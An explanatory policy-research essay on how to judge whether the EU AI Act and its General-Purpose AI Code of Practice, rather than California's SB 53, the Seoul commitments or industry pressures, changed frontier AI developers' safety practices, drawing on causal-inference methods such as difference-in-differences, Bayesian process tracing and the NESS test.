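# How to tell whether EU rules, rather than other pressures, changed what frontier AI developers do

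## The rules and pressures that could explain a change

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the first comprehensive law on AI, took effect in August 2024, and EU governments welcomed it as a law that could set a global standard. Since 2 August 2025, part of the Act has imposed legal duties on frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Over the same period, these companies have also come under a California law, made voluntary commitments to governments, had competitors to imitate and dealt with accidents involving their own models. EU law is therefore one of several possible causes of any change in their conduct.

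Suppose that in the spring of 2026 a US developer publishes a new safety framework, a document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. By then, EU and California rules both called for one. The company had also promised governments such a document two years earlier, and its main competitors had already published theirs. Any of these could have been reason enough. To tell them apart, we need to know what each rule requires, of whom, and since when.

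### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have technical documentation and a policy for complying with EU copyright law. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, puts the threshold for this article at 10^23 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train the model. Article 55 applies only to providers of a "model with systemic risk", the Act's class for the most capable models. They must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

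The Act presumes that a model belongs to this upper class if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers, can exempt a model above that threshold or designate one below it. The experts who chaired the drafting of the detailed safety rules assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under Article 55. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that the threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, many of them well behind the frontier.

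Article 55 is short and general. The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters help companies meet Article 53, and its third chapter, Safety and Security, helps them meet Article 55. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission offers signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty in return. CSET describes the benefit as a "presumption of conformity", but under the Code's opening objectives, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties under Article 55, but must show the AI Office that it meets them in some other adequate way.

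The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains ten commitments. A signatory first writes a framework that, for each systemic risk, normally defines measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one the model has not yet reached, and describes the safeguards each tier would require. The signatory also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. It sends the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of approving it internally.

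Before a model goes on the EU market, the signatory works through a fixed sequence: identify the risks, analyse each one, decide whether it is acceptable, and if it is not, add safeguards and start again. Four risks are always on the list:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyber offence
- harmful manipulation, which the Code defines as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among high-stakes decision-makers.

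The results go into a Safety and Security Model Report. The company must send it to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market, though a company acting in good faith can file an interim version and take up to 15 more business days for the rest. In the report, the company must justify its judgement that the risks are acceptable and include all relevant evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The company must normally update the reports for its most capable models every six months.

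The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's power to demand information, obtain access to models or order recalls began only on 2 August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. For models already on the market when the duties began, SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives 2027 as the start of enforcement. So for a full year companies had a legal obligation that the AI Office could not yet enforce. They could have made changes in that year to prepare for enforcement, to keep on good terms with the regulator or for reasons unrelated to the EU.

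The Act allows fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of most of its obligations, according to privacy lawyer Haley Fine's comparison, *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*. A company with a turnover of 10 billion euros could owe up to 300 million euros.

### Who signed the Code

- **July 2025.** Meta announced that it would not sign. OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic voiced support, as CSET noted that month.
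- **1 August 2025.** The Commission named 26 first signatories, among them Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews.
- **Current list (undated).** The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page names 21 companies that have signed in full. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The other 14 are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI has signed the Safety and Security chapter only.

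The Commission does not explain why the current list is shorter than the first count. The total matters little for frontier developers, because most signatories are smaller companies. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models and tracks the laws on them, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the safety chapter.

### California, Seoul and the later state laws

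California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the closest rival explanation. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, five months after the EU duties began. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with more than 500 million dollars in revenue the previous year.

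Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" on its website and follow it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model. Large developers must summarise in this report their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of a billion dollars in damage. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large ones must also send that office a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. The law gives employees who work on risk special protection if they report dangers to the authorities. The attorney general can seek up to 1 million dollars per violation, including when a large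 developer fails to follow its own framework.

SB 53's threshold is ten times the EU's, which in principle leaves a group of models under EU law alone. The size of that group is uncertain. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that, as of May 2026, around fifteen models fell between 10^25 and 10^26 operations and only three were above that range (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5). By those estimates, SB 53 would cover only xAI and OpenAI. However, METR counts Google and Anthropic among the companies that the state laws govern. Epoch AI's figures are outside estimates, so they are weak grounds for treating any leading developer as exempt from California's rules.

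The Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) are older than both. Leading AI companies (20 by CSIS's count) made them at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, fourteen months before the Commission published the Code. The companies promised to assess and mitigate severe risks, secure their models and publish a safety framework. The commitments have no legal force, and companies have kept them unevenly. Even so, a company that published a framework in 2026 may have been carrying out a plan it made in 2024.

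Two more state laws take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles SB 53 but requires a more detailed framework and gives companies 72 hours to report a critical incident. Illinois SB 315 sets the same 72-hour limit, but its requirements for a framework and an annual independent audit start on 1 January 2028. The audit checks whether the company followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe. Both laws carry penalties similar to California's, and Illinois adds 1,000 dollars a day for operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. Neither law can have compelled anything in 2026, though a company revising its framework that year might well have done so with New York's law in mind.

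### What each rule requires that the others do not

The table compares the Code with SB 53 and the Seoul commitments. Italics mark the distinctive provisions, which are requirements that appear in only one column.

| | The Code | SB 53 | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risks covered** | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; *harmful manipulation*; *other systemic risks the company identifies, including risks to fundamental rights* | CBRN; loss of control; cyberattacks by a model acting largely on its own; *murder, assault, extortion or theft by such a model* | Severe risks, with no fixed list |
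| **Framework** | Required; *unredacted copy to the AI Office*; *estimates of when models will pass the highest risk tier reached so far* | Required of large developers | Promised |
| **Model report** | *Model Report to the AI Office by market launch, normally updated every six months for the most capable models* | *Public transparency report by deployment*; *summaries of internal-use risk to the state, normally every three months* | No separate report |
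| **Incident reporting** | *2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death*; 15 for other serious harm | 15 days; *24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent* | No deadline |
| **Outside evaluation** | *Required, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company can find no qualified evaluator* | Company discloses the role of any outside evaluators | No firm duty |
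| **What must be public** | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk | Framework and transparency report, with redactions | Framework, in full or in part |
| **Penalty** | None of its own; under the AI Act, up to 15 million euros or 3% of turnover | Up to 1 million dollars per violation | None |

All three call for a framework, a risk assessment and safeguards, so the existence of these in 2026 doesn't by itself show which rule produced them. Both laws include the 15-day deadline, so a company that adopts it could be following either.

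The row on publication applies to the developer in the opening example. The Code requires companies to send their frameworks to the AI Office, which treats them as confidential, and to publish a summary only under certain conditions. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish the framework itself. A developer that puts a complete framework online has done more than the Code requires and roughly what SB 53 requires, so publication is better evidence of influence from SB 53, or from the earlier Seoul commitments, than from the Code. Evidence of EU influence would have to come from the framework's content, such as a chapter on harmful manipulation, a risk SB 53 does not list, or a forecast of when the company's models will pass the highest risk tier they have reached.

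Some differences between the rules are too small to help much in telling which one changed a developer's behaviour. The Code's category of cyber offence includes models that help human attackers, whereas SB 53 covers attacks that a model carries out with little human involvement. Testing only for help to human attackers is in principle closer to the EU text, but it is weak evidence of EU influence because any developer worried about misuse would run such tests anyway.

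Outside evaluation is a more promising sign of EU influence, because California legislators dropped the same requirement. According to CSIS, they added a duty to retain a third-party evaluator to the SB 53 bill in July 2025, but it was not in the final text. The Code's version stayed in despite industry objections that it went beyond the Act. Of the three sets of rules, only the Code makes outside evaluators the default for a new frontier model.

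### Pressures that come from outside these rules

Companies also respond to one another. Once several leading developers publish frameworks and detailed model reports, a company without them looks careless to customers, journalists and its own staff. Accidents change companies' behaviour more quickly. A company whose model has caused harm, or nearly has, will usually tighten its controls even if no regulator has asked it to, and the new controls may look just like those a law would have required.

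The US federal government added another pressure in 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. According to CSIS, the White House then considered reviewing the most capable models before release, and in June settled on a voluntary scheme in which companies can give the government early access. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing centre, agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their unreleased models, adding to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. If a developer expanded its pre-release testing in the summer of 2026, US federal pressure is as plausible a reason as EU rules.

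Another difficulty is that some of the same people helped shape both the EU and California rules. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, had earlier supported SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair for the Code's transparency chapter and co-wrote the expert report that Newsom commissioned after the veto. The same few companies lobbied on every text. CSIS concludes that the rules evolved together and that the EU probably did not export its model. Fine instead presents SB 53 as California following the EU, as it did with privacy law. The thresholds support CSIS's account, because most of the state bills took their 10^26 figure from President Biden's 2023 executive order, and the EU negotiators, who were working at about the same time, also used that order as a benchmark.

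Companies also influenced the rules. CSIS observes that the state bills that became law were the modest ones, which resembled what the industry already did, and Anthropic published a proposed transparency framework expressly as a recommendation to legislators. When a company's conduct matches a rule, the rule's drafters may therefore have copied the conduct.

### Direct legal reach and the Brussels effect

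The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU standards to the rest of the world. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish two forms of it. In the de facto form, companies choose to apply EU rules outside the EU because one standard is cheaper or more convenient than several. In the de jure form, other governments adopt rules modelled on the EU's. The dispute between Fine and CSIS over the origins of SB 53 is about the de jure form, but the de facto form is the relevant one for company conduct.

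Either form is easy to confuse with plain legal obligation. The AI Act binds any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever its headquarters are. When OpenAI sends the AI Office a Model Report for a model it sells in France, it is only complying with the law of a place where it does business. A de facto effect would mean going beyond that obligation, for example by testing for harmful manipulation in a model that the company never offers in the EU, or by giving users in Texas a safeguard that only the EU rules require.

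Siegmann and Anderljung list the conditions that make such behaviour likely:

- a large market that multinational companies already serve
- rules that are stricter than those elsewhere on at least some points
- a regulator with the capacity to write and enforce good rules
- demand that does not fall much when compliance raises costs or lowers quality
- a high cost of keeping separate versions of a product.

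EU rules can add to a company's conduct in America only where they require more than California does, which is why their distinctive provisions matter so much. Opinions differ on how far the rules go beyond existing industry practice. CSET judged in July 2025 that the safety chapter went far beyond what the industry was doing, while CSIS reports that the major developers already had many of its measures in place.

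The cost of training separate versions probably makes a de facto effect more likely for the models themselves. CSET argues that companies are unlikely to train different models for different jurisdictions, because training one above 10^25 operations is so expensive. A change made in training, such as teaching the model to refuse certain requests, would then reach users everywhere. This reasoning is much weaker for measures added after training, such as output filters, access rules and reports to a regulator, because a company can vary these by country at modest cost.

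Predictions about the AI Act itself are less settled. Siegmann and Anderljung wrote in August 2022, when the draft Act had no special rules for general-purpose models. They were most confident of a Brussels effect for "high-risk" products such as medical devices, and thought only that the models beneath those products might see a similar effect. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, expects a weaker effect. He argues that because the technology is so uncertain, regulators will watch one another and borrow selectively, with no single rule-setter, and that the Act's procedural and open-ended text is better suited to that pattern. He explicitly presents this as a forecast, and it deals more with how governments learn from each other than with how companies respond to binding duties.

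For frontier developers that sell in Europe, the first question is whether a direct legal duty changed what they did. Showing a Brussels effect as well requires evidence from models, users or practices that the Act does not cover.

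## What would show that a rule caused a change

Suppose a frontier developer begins testing its models for harmful manipulation in 2026. Saying that EU law caused this means that without the law, the company would have tested less, later or not at all. What the company would have done without the law, all else being equal, is called the counterfactual. The law's causal effect is the difference between the counterfactual and what happened.

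*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) uses Y(1) for the outcome with a policy and Y(0) for the outcome without it. The effect on one company is Y(1) − Y(0). Researchers usually want the average of this difference over everyone the policy reached. The paper uses the example of US states that expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The effect is the share of people with insurance in those states minus the share who would have had it without the expansion. Nobody can observe both figures for the same state and year, just as nobody can observe Anthropic in a 2026 without the AI Act. Every causal claim therefore relies on some estimate of Y(0).

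The gap between what companies did and what they would have done otherwise also depends on which rule we assume never existed. If we remove only the Code, companies would still have had to comply with Article 55 of the AI Act, perhaps by other means, whereas removing the Act removes both. The Act could therefore have changed a company's behaviour a great deal even if the Code changed almost nothing.

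### Why comparing before and after is not enough

The simplest way to estimate what a company would have done without a rule is to look at what it did before the rule. By that method, the EU's effect looks large. The Code came out in mid-2025, and the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science for governments, found that the number of companies with safety frameworks more than doubled that year, to at least 12.

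Other events could also explain the increase. In the next full edition of the same review, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list the frameworks of twelve developers. All twelve had signed the Seoul commitments, including Meta, which refused to sign the Code. Those commitments, made in 2024, explain the increase at least as well as the Code does. The causes are even harder to separate after the summer, because SB 53 followed so soon after the EU duties.

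The models were also becoming more capable. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings in their tests, or that they could not rule out dangerous capabilities. These developers added safeguards as a precaution. More capable models would have led to more safeguards in 2025 under almost any rules, so a researcher who only compares safeguards before and after a rule would wrongly attribute that increase to the rule.

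Companies also act ahead of deadlines. The text of Article 55 was final by August 2024, a year before it applied, so a company could have spent the first half of 2025 preparing for it. Comparing the company's conduct before and after the start date would then understate the EU's influence, because the earlier conduct would already reflect part of it. The comparison could also overstate that influence, since a company that made a change in October 2025, after the EU start date, may have been preparing for California's rules in January.

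### Difference-in-differences

A better estimate uses a comparison group, companies less exposed to the rule. If both groups face the same technical progress, the same competitors and the same American laws, then the change in the comparison group shows roughly what those pressures would have done on their own. Difference-in-differences is the standard method for this:

effect = (change among companies under the rule) − (change in the comparison group)

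Suppose researchers score companies' safety practices from 0 to 100, before and after the Code. The numbers here are invented.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Signatories** | 30 | 45 | 15 |
| **Non-signatories** | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| **Estimated effect** | | | **5** |

The signatories gained 15 points, from 30 to 45, while the non-signatories gained 10. Assuming the signatories would also have gained 10 points without the Code, they would have reached 40, so the estimated effect of the Code is 5 points.

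The estimate depends mainly on the assumption of "parallel trends", which means that without the rule, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Roth and colleagues explain that the groups can still start at different levels, as they do in the example. Parallel trends is a strong assumption for a voluntary code, because a company that already plans to expand its testing gives up little by signing. The signatories may therefore be the companies that were improving fastest anyway. If they would have gained 13 points without the Code, its true effect is 2 points.

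Researchers usually check this assumption by asking whether the two groups moved in parallel before the rule. Roth and colleagues warn that such checks often miss real differences. Most safety frameworks are also so recent that there is little earlier history to check. Roth and colleagues describe a more cautious approach, which assumes that any divergence from other causes after the rule was no larger than the largest one before it. If the two groups' changes had differed by up to 3 points in earlier periods, the answer in the example would be a range from 2 to 8 points.

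A second assumption is that nobody reacted early. *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (2025) shows that when companies react early, the standard formula gives the true effect minus the effect of anticipation. If 4 of the signatories' initial 30 points came from preparing for the Code, their real starting point was 26 and their real gain 19, which makes the effect 9 instead of 5. *Bounds for Treatment Effects in the Presence of Anticipatory Behavior* (2021) also finds that this kind of preparation tends to push the estimate towards zero.

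The third assumption, that the rule does not affect the comparison group, is the hardest to defend here because the AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign the Code. Non-signatories may also copy signatories or hire the same outside evaluators. Suppose that 6 of the non-signatories' 10 points were due to EU law. Other pressures then account for only 4 points, the signatories would have reached 34 without the EU, and the true effect on them is 45 − 34 = 11, more than twice the estimate. Butts (2021) proves in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers* that, in general, the formula subtracts any effect the rule has on the comparison group, so a helpful rule that also helps that group looks weaker than it is.

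Both figures can be correct because they measure different effects. If signatories would also have gained 6 points from the Act alone, signing added 5 and EU law as a whole added 11. Butts similarly distinguishes the effect of switching one unit's status while all the others keep theirs from the total effect of the policy. A study that compares signatories with non-signatories comes closer to measuring the effect of signing, so reporting its result as the effect of EU law would be a mistake.

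Research on Empowerment Zones, a US federal programme that gave businesses incentives to locate in poor neighbourhoods, shows how much the choice of comparison group can matter. Butts describes two studies. One compared the zones with neighbourhoods, mostly far away, that had qualified for the programme but been turned down, and found a significant fall in poverty. The other compared the zones with areas within 1,000 feet of them and found no significant effect. Butts points out that both results make sense if the programme also helped the areas just outside the zones.

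The remedy is to use a comparison group that the rule does not affect. Where a policy spills over, *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) restricts the valid group to units that are neither subject to the policy nor exposed to it. Few frontier developers meet that condition. Meta and xAI are the obvious candidates because they did not sign the full Code, but the Act still applies to both. A developer that serves only its home market in Asia would be further from EU law, but it would also face different customers, competitors and governments, which makes the parallel trends assumption less plausible.

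Even a perfect comparison group would leave very few companies to compare. Roth and colleagues note that the usual statistical methods assume many units in both groups and can perform poorly when the rule covers only a few. One alternative is a permutation test, which measures how often a random grouping of the companies would produce a gap as large as the real one. With six companies, four of them signatories, only 15 groupings are possible. Even if the real grouping shows the largest gap of all 15, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 15, or about 7%, which most researchers would not call statistically significant.

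### Process tracing

When there are too few companies for statistics, researchers can use process tracing, which means systematically using evidence from inside a single case to decide between explanations. A researcher studying a developer's new framework might look at its wording, the dates of its drafts, what employees say about it and what the company told investors. For each piece of evidence, the researcher asks how likely it would be if the EU rule had mattered, and how likely if it had not.

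Bayes' theorem turns those two probabilities into an updated degree of confidence:

updated confidence = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the researcher's confidence, before seeing the evidence, that the EU rule mattered. The probability of the evidence is a if the rule mattered and b if it did not.

Suppose a researcher starts with no view either way, so p is 0.5. The company's new framework contains a distinctive provision, such as a forecast of when its models will pass the highest risk tier they have reached. The researcher judges that such a forecast would appear with probability 0.8 if the EU mattered and 0.1 if it did not. The researcher's confidence that the EU mattered then rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.05), or about 0.89.

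Now suppose the only evidence is that the framework came out shortly after the EU duties began. That timing would be somewhat likely if the EU rules mattered (0.6), but also fairly likely if they did not (0.4), since so much else happened in those months. The updated confidence is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2), or 0.6, only slightly higher than the initial 0.5. The size of the update depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 8 for the distinctive provision and 1.5 for the timing.

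Missing evidence also lowers confidence that the EU mattered. If the framework contained no such forecast, confidence would fall from 0.5 to about 0.18. If the framework had been published at some other time, confidence would fall only to 0.4.

All these inputs are judgements, because no one has a set of past cases with known causes from which to calculate the 0.8 and the 0.1. The results are also sensitive to them. If the company's researchers had been publishing similar forecasts for years, 0.4 might be a fairer figure than 0.1, and the updated confidence would drop from 0.89 to 0.67. A sceptic who kept the 0.1 but started at 0.2 instead of 0.5 would also end at 0.67. Writing the numbers down lets a critic say which one is wrong.

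Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they are independent. If the forecast and the timing are independent, together they raise confidence to 0.92. A company blog post that repeats the forecast adds almost nothing, because the company would have written it anyway once the forecast was in the framework. A researcher who counted the post as fresh evidence of equal strength would reach 0.98 and be far too confident. Similarly, a signatory that says it acted "because of the Code" may be telling the truth, but it has reason to tell its regulator that even if it isn't true.

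Process tracing can explain how and why a cause produced a result, but it cannot estimate the net effect of an intervention, according to *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a short guide from the development research institute IIED. A confidence of 0.89 means that the EU rule very probably played some part, not that it accounts for 89% of the change.

### When two laws would each have been enough

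Evidence that the EU rule mattered is not evidence against SB 53 having mattered too, because a company can have two good reasons for the same decision. Such cases are hard to fit to the ordinary idea of a cause.

The "but for" test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes it as by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in English and American criminal and injury law. The definition of a causal effect as the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the cause relies on the same comparison.

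The "but for" test fails when two or more causes were each enough to produce the result, which is called overdetermination. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) gives the example of a firing squad in which Alice's bullet passes through Ben's heart at the same moment as Cynthia's passes through his brain. Because either shot alone would have killed Ben, he would still have died if only one of them had fired. The test therefore implies that neither of them killed him.

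Suppose a large developer adopts its first safety framework in February 2026, when both EU law and SB 53 require one. If either law had not existed, the developer would still have written a framework to comply with the other. Under the "but for" test, neither law caused the framework, although the company wrote it because of legal requirements. Even a perfectly executed difference-in-differences study of either law would find no effect on whether the framework exists. Such cases may become more common. CSIS sees an emerging consensus on requiring companies to adopt and publish safety frameworks, and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the laws already passed.

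In a 1985 article, the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a different test, known as NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set). Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belonged to a group of existing conditions that was enough to produce the result but would not have been enough without it. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) traces the idea to earlier work by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, and writes the simplest case of two sufficient causes as "A or B".

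The EU duty, the developer's wish to sell in Europe and its readiness to obey the law are together enough to produce a framework. Without the duty, the other two are not enough, so the duty is a cause under the test. SB 53 is a cause for the same reason. The test also works when several pressures combine. Suppose a company will hire outside evaluators if any two of three pressures are present (EU law, a competitor that already does so, and a large customer that asks for it), and all three are. No single pressure is necessary or sufficient, but each is a necessary part of a sufficient pair, so all three are causes.

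The NESS test can show whether an EU rule contributed to a result, but not whether the result depended on the rule. The "but for" test addresses dependence, which a legislator needs to know about before repealing the rule. In *Causation*, Wright and Puppe (2016) make the same distinction in injury law. They separate whether an act caused the harm from whether the victim would have suffered it anyway, and the second question matters for deciding what the defendant owes. In their view, the "but for" test is only a special case that works when there is no overdetermination.

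To apply the NESS test, a researcher must know what would have been enough to cause the change, and a duty on paper is enough only if the company would have acted on it. A developer that doubted the AI Office would ever fine anyone might have ignored the EU duty without SB 53, in which case the EU duty was not part of any sufficient set. So the researcher still has to judge how the company would have behaved, as with the other methods.

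The order of events also matters. When two causes would each have been enough to produce a harm and one acts first, courts hold the person responsible for that one liable, and not the person responsible for the other, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If a company adopted its first framework in August 2025 to meet the EU duty, it did so before California had any law on the subject. SB 53 therefore cannot have been a cause of that decision, even though it would have forced the same one five months later. If a company adopted its framework in 2024 to honour the Seoul commitments, neither law caused the adoption. Either law could explain only later revisions to the framework and why it is still in force.

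### When one law works through another

So far, this report has treated the EU rules and SB 53 as separate causes. But if the EU rules helped to shape SB 53, part of what companies do to comply with SB 53 is an indirect effect of EU law. SB 53 is then a mediator, a step between the EU rules and the change in what companies do.

Suppose the EU rules raise a company's safety score by 7 points. Four points come from the company's direct response to EU law, and the other 3 come from provisions that California took from the EU and that the company follows because of California's SB 53. A researcher who holds SB 53 fixed, by comparing only companies that it covers equally, will find an effect of 4 points. That correctly measures what EU law adds to California's, but it leaves out 3 points of the difference between what the company does now and what it would be doing had the EU never legislated.

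Siegmann and Anderljung expected governments to copy EU rules because the rules looked well made, because the EU promoted them in international bodies, or because trade with the EU depended on them. They also argued that once companies follow EU rules in the products they sell elsewhere, similar laws in those places are easier to pass because they add little to the companies' costs. They thought China was more likely than the United States to adopt EU-style AI rules.

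Whether to hold SB 53 fixed therefore depends on how much the EU influenced it, which is disputed. If the EU had no influence on SB 53, the law is a rival cause, and a researcher who doesn't hold it fixed will attribute its effects to the EU. If the EU influenced it heavily, holding it fixed hides part of the EU's effect. When the history is uncertain, a researcher can report both figures, 4 and 7 in the example, and state the assumption behind each.

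Even the direct effect of 4 points may be an underestimate, because industry practice probably influenced both SB 53 and the companies' conduct. Without the EU's example, California might have passed the same law only if more of the industry had already been doing what it required. So if we hold SB 53 fixed and remove the EU rules, we may be comparing the real companies with a more careful industry, which would have scored higher even without any law.

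### Four kinds of change

"Did the EU change what companies do?" can mean at least four things, and each may have a different cause.

- **Writing a practice down.** A company that has tested its models for years describes the tests in a formal document. This costs little, and any rule that demands a document can explain it.
- **Publishing it.** The company puts the document where outsiders can read it. A duty to publish can explain this, and so can pressure from customers or journalists.
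- **Changing it.** The company does something it did not do before, such as running a new test, hiring an outside evaluator or delaying a launch. To show this, a researcher needs evidence of the earlier practice as well as the new one.
- **Keeping it when it becomes costly.** A competitor is about to release a better model, the tests are not finished, and the company waits anyway.

Even simple counts can combine different kinds of change. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* counted companies that had frameworks. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies "published or updated" one in 2025, a figure that includes both first editions and revisions. Neither count shows whether anyone at those companies worked differently afterwards. Bengio and colleagues also note that the frameworks' practical impact depends on how well companies implement them.

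Law may matter most for the last kind of change. OpenAI's framework, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, requires the company to halt further development of a model that reaches its "critical" risk level until specified safeguards are in place. The company wrote that rule itself when following it required no sacrifice, but keeping it could one day mean losing months of progress to a competitor. A study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

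A law could therefore be redundant when a company adopts a practice but later prevent the company from dropping it. Both the EU rules and SB 53 could have this effect, since both require a company to follow its framework. If the size of the penalty is what keeps a developer following its framework, the EU rules are the more likely cause, because their maximum fine for a big company is much larger. This holds only if the developer expects the AI Office to use its powers.

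The most informative kinds of change are also the hardest to see. Few outsiders can check whether a company follows its published framework. Bengio and colleagues found that outside assessments of compliance were still limited because most frameworks were new, public information was scarce and there were no standardised external audits.

### Three kinds of pressure

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field come to resemble one another, and distinguished three kinds of pressure. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others on whom an organisation depends. Imitative pressure (their term is "mimetic") is strongest when nobody is sure what works, so copying a respected competitor feels safer than inventing something. Professional pressure ("normative") comes from people with the same training and contacts,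 who bring the same ideas of good practice to their different employers.

All three are plausible among frontier developers. The developers now have legal duties, and the science of testing for severe risks is immature, which encourages them to imitate each other. Their safety staff also read the same papers, move between the same few companies and work with the same outside evaluators.

Coercion, imitation and professional pressure should each leave different traces. If companies change because of coercion, those with more legal exposure should change more, and close to the dates when the law applies or enforcement begins. If they change through imitation, followers should adopt a leader's categories and even its wording, whether or not the law covers them. A practice that comes from professional pressure should appear in research papers and evaluators' guidance before it appears in any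 rule, and then spread as people change jobs. These are tendencies, and one document can show traces of all three.

The three pressures can also act in sequence. Suppose EU law forces one company to test for manipulation, a competitor outside the law's reach copies it, and within two years every safety team regards the test as normal. The law coerced only the first company, but it is part of the reason all of them run the test. Companies outside the law's reach are then a contaminated comparison group, because the law has influenced them too. DiMaggio and Powell also warned that organisations can grow more alike without any evidence that the shared practice makes them work better. That applies at every step here, so even if every developer tests for manipulation, this does not show that the tests reduce it.

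In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues concluded, in the field's most prominent scientific review, that it was "too early to assess in detail" how the new requirements in the EU, South Korea and California would affect companies' risk management or actual harm. California's SB 53 had then been in effect for about a month, and the Commission could not enforce the EU duties for another six months.

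## Evidence from large samples: privacy law and companies that cite the AI Act

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect in May 2018. It restricts how organisations collect and use personal data, and gives people rights such as obtaining a copy of their data or having it erased. The GDPR is a standard example of a Brussels effect, in which companies choose to apply EU rules outside the EU. Researchers have tested that claim on samples of hundreds or thousands of websites. Studies of frontier AI cannot use such large samples because there are only about a dozen frontier developers.

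Much of the support for the claim came from a few famous companies. In the spring of 2018, Google and Facebook announced major changes to how they handled personal data and applied the new policies to users everywhere, including in the United States. They had no legal duty to include American users, because the GDPR does not cover dealings between an American business and an American customer. Many commentators concluded that treating Europeans and Americans differently must cost more than giving everyone the European standard. The legal scholar Jens Frankenreiter objected in ProMarket that most such conclusions rested on little more than anecdotes.

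### What American websites promised Americans

*Cost-Based California Effects* (Frankenreiter, 2022), which circulated earlier as *The Missing "California Effect" in Data Privacy Law*, makes the idea of a California effect more precise. The name comes from California's strict limits on car emissions, which many people believe led manufacturers to build cleaner cars for the whole country. In a cost-based effect, a company applies the strictest standard to everyone because treating customers differently in each place would cost too much.

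He illustrates this with a hypothetical manufacturer that sells plastic widgets in two neighbouring countries. One country then requires widgets to be made of steel, which is more expensive. Normally the manufacturer would sell steel widgets there and keep selling plastic ones in the other country. But if making both kinds raises its costs enough, it will switch entirely to steel, even though customers in the second country would prefer the cheaper plastic.

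A company might also extend a strict standard because some customers will pay for it, or because it wants a reputation for high standards. Frankenreiter treats these motives separately from cost, and the motive affects how long the behaviour is likely to last. A company that wants a good reputation can drop the standard when the reputation is no longer worth the expense, while one that wants to avoid the cost of two versions will keep a single version for as long as two cost more.

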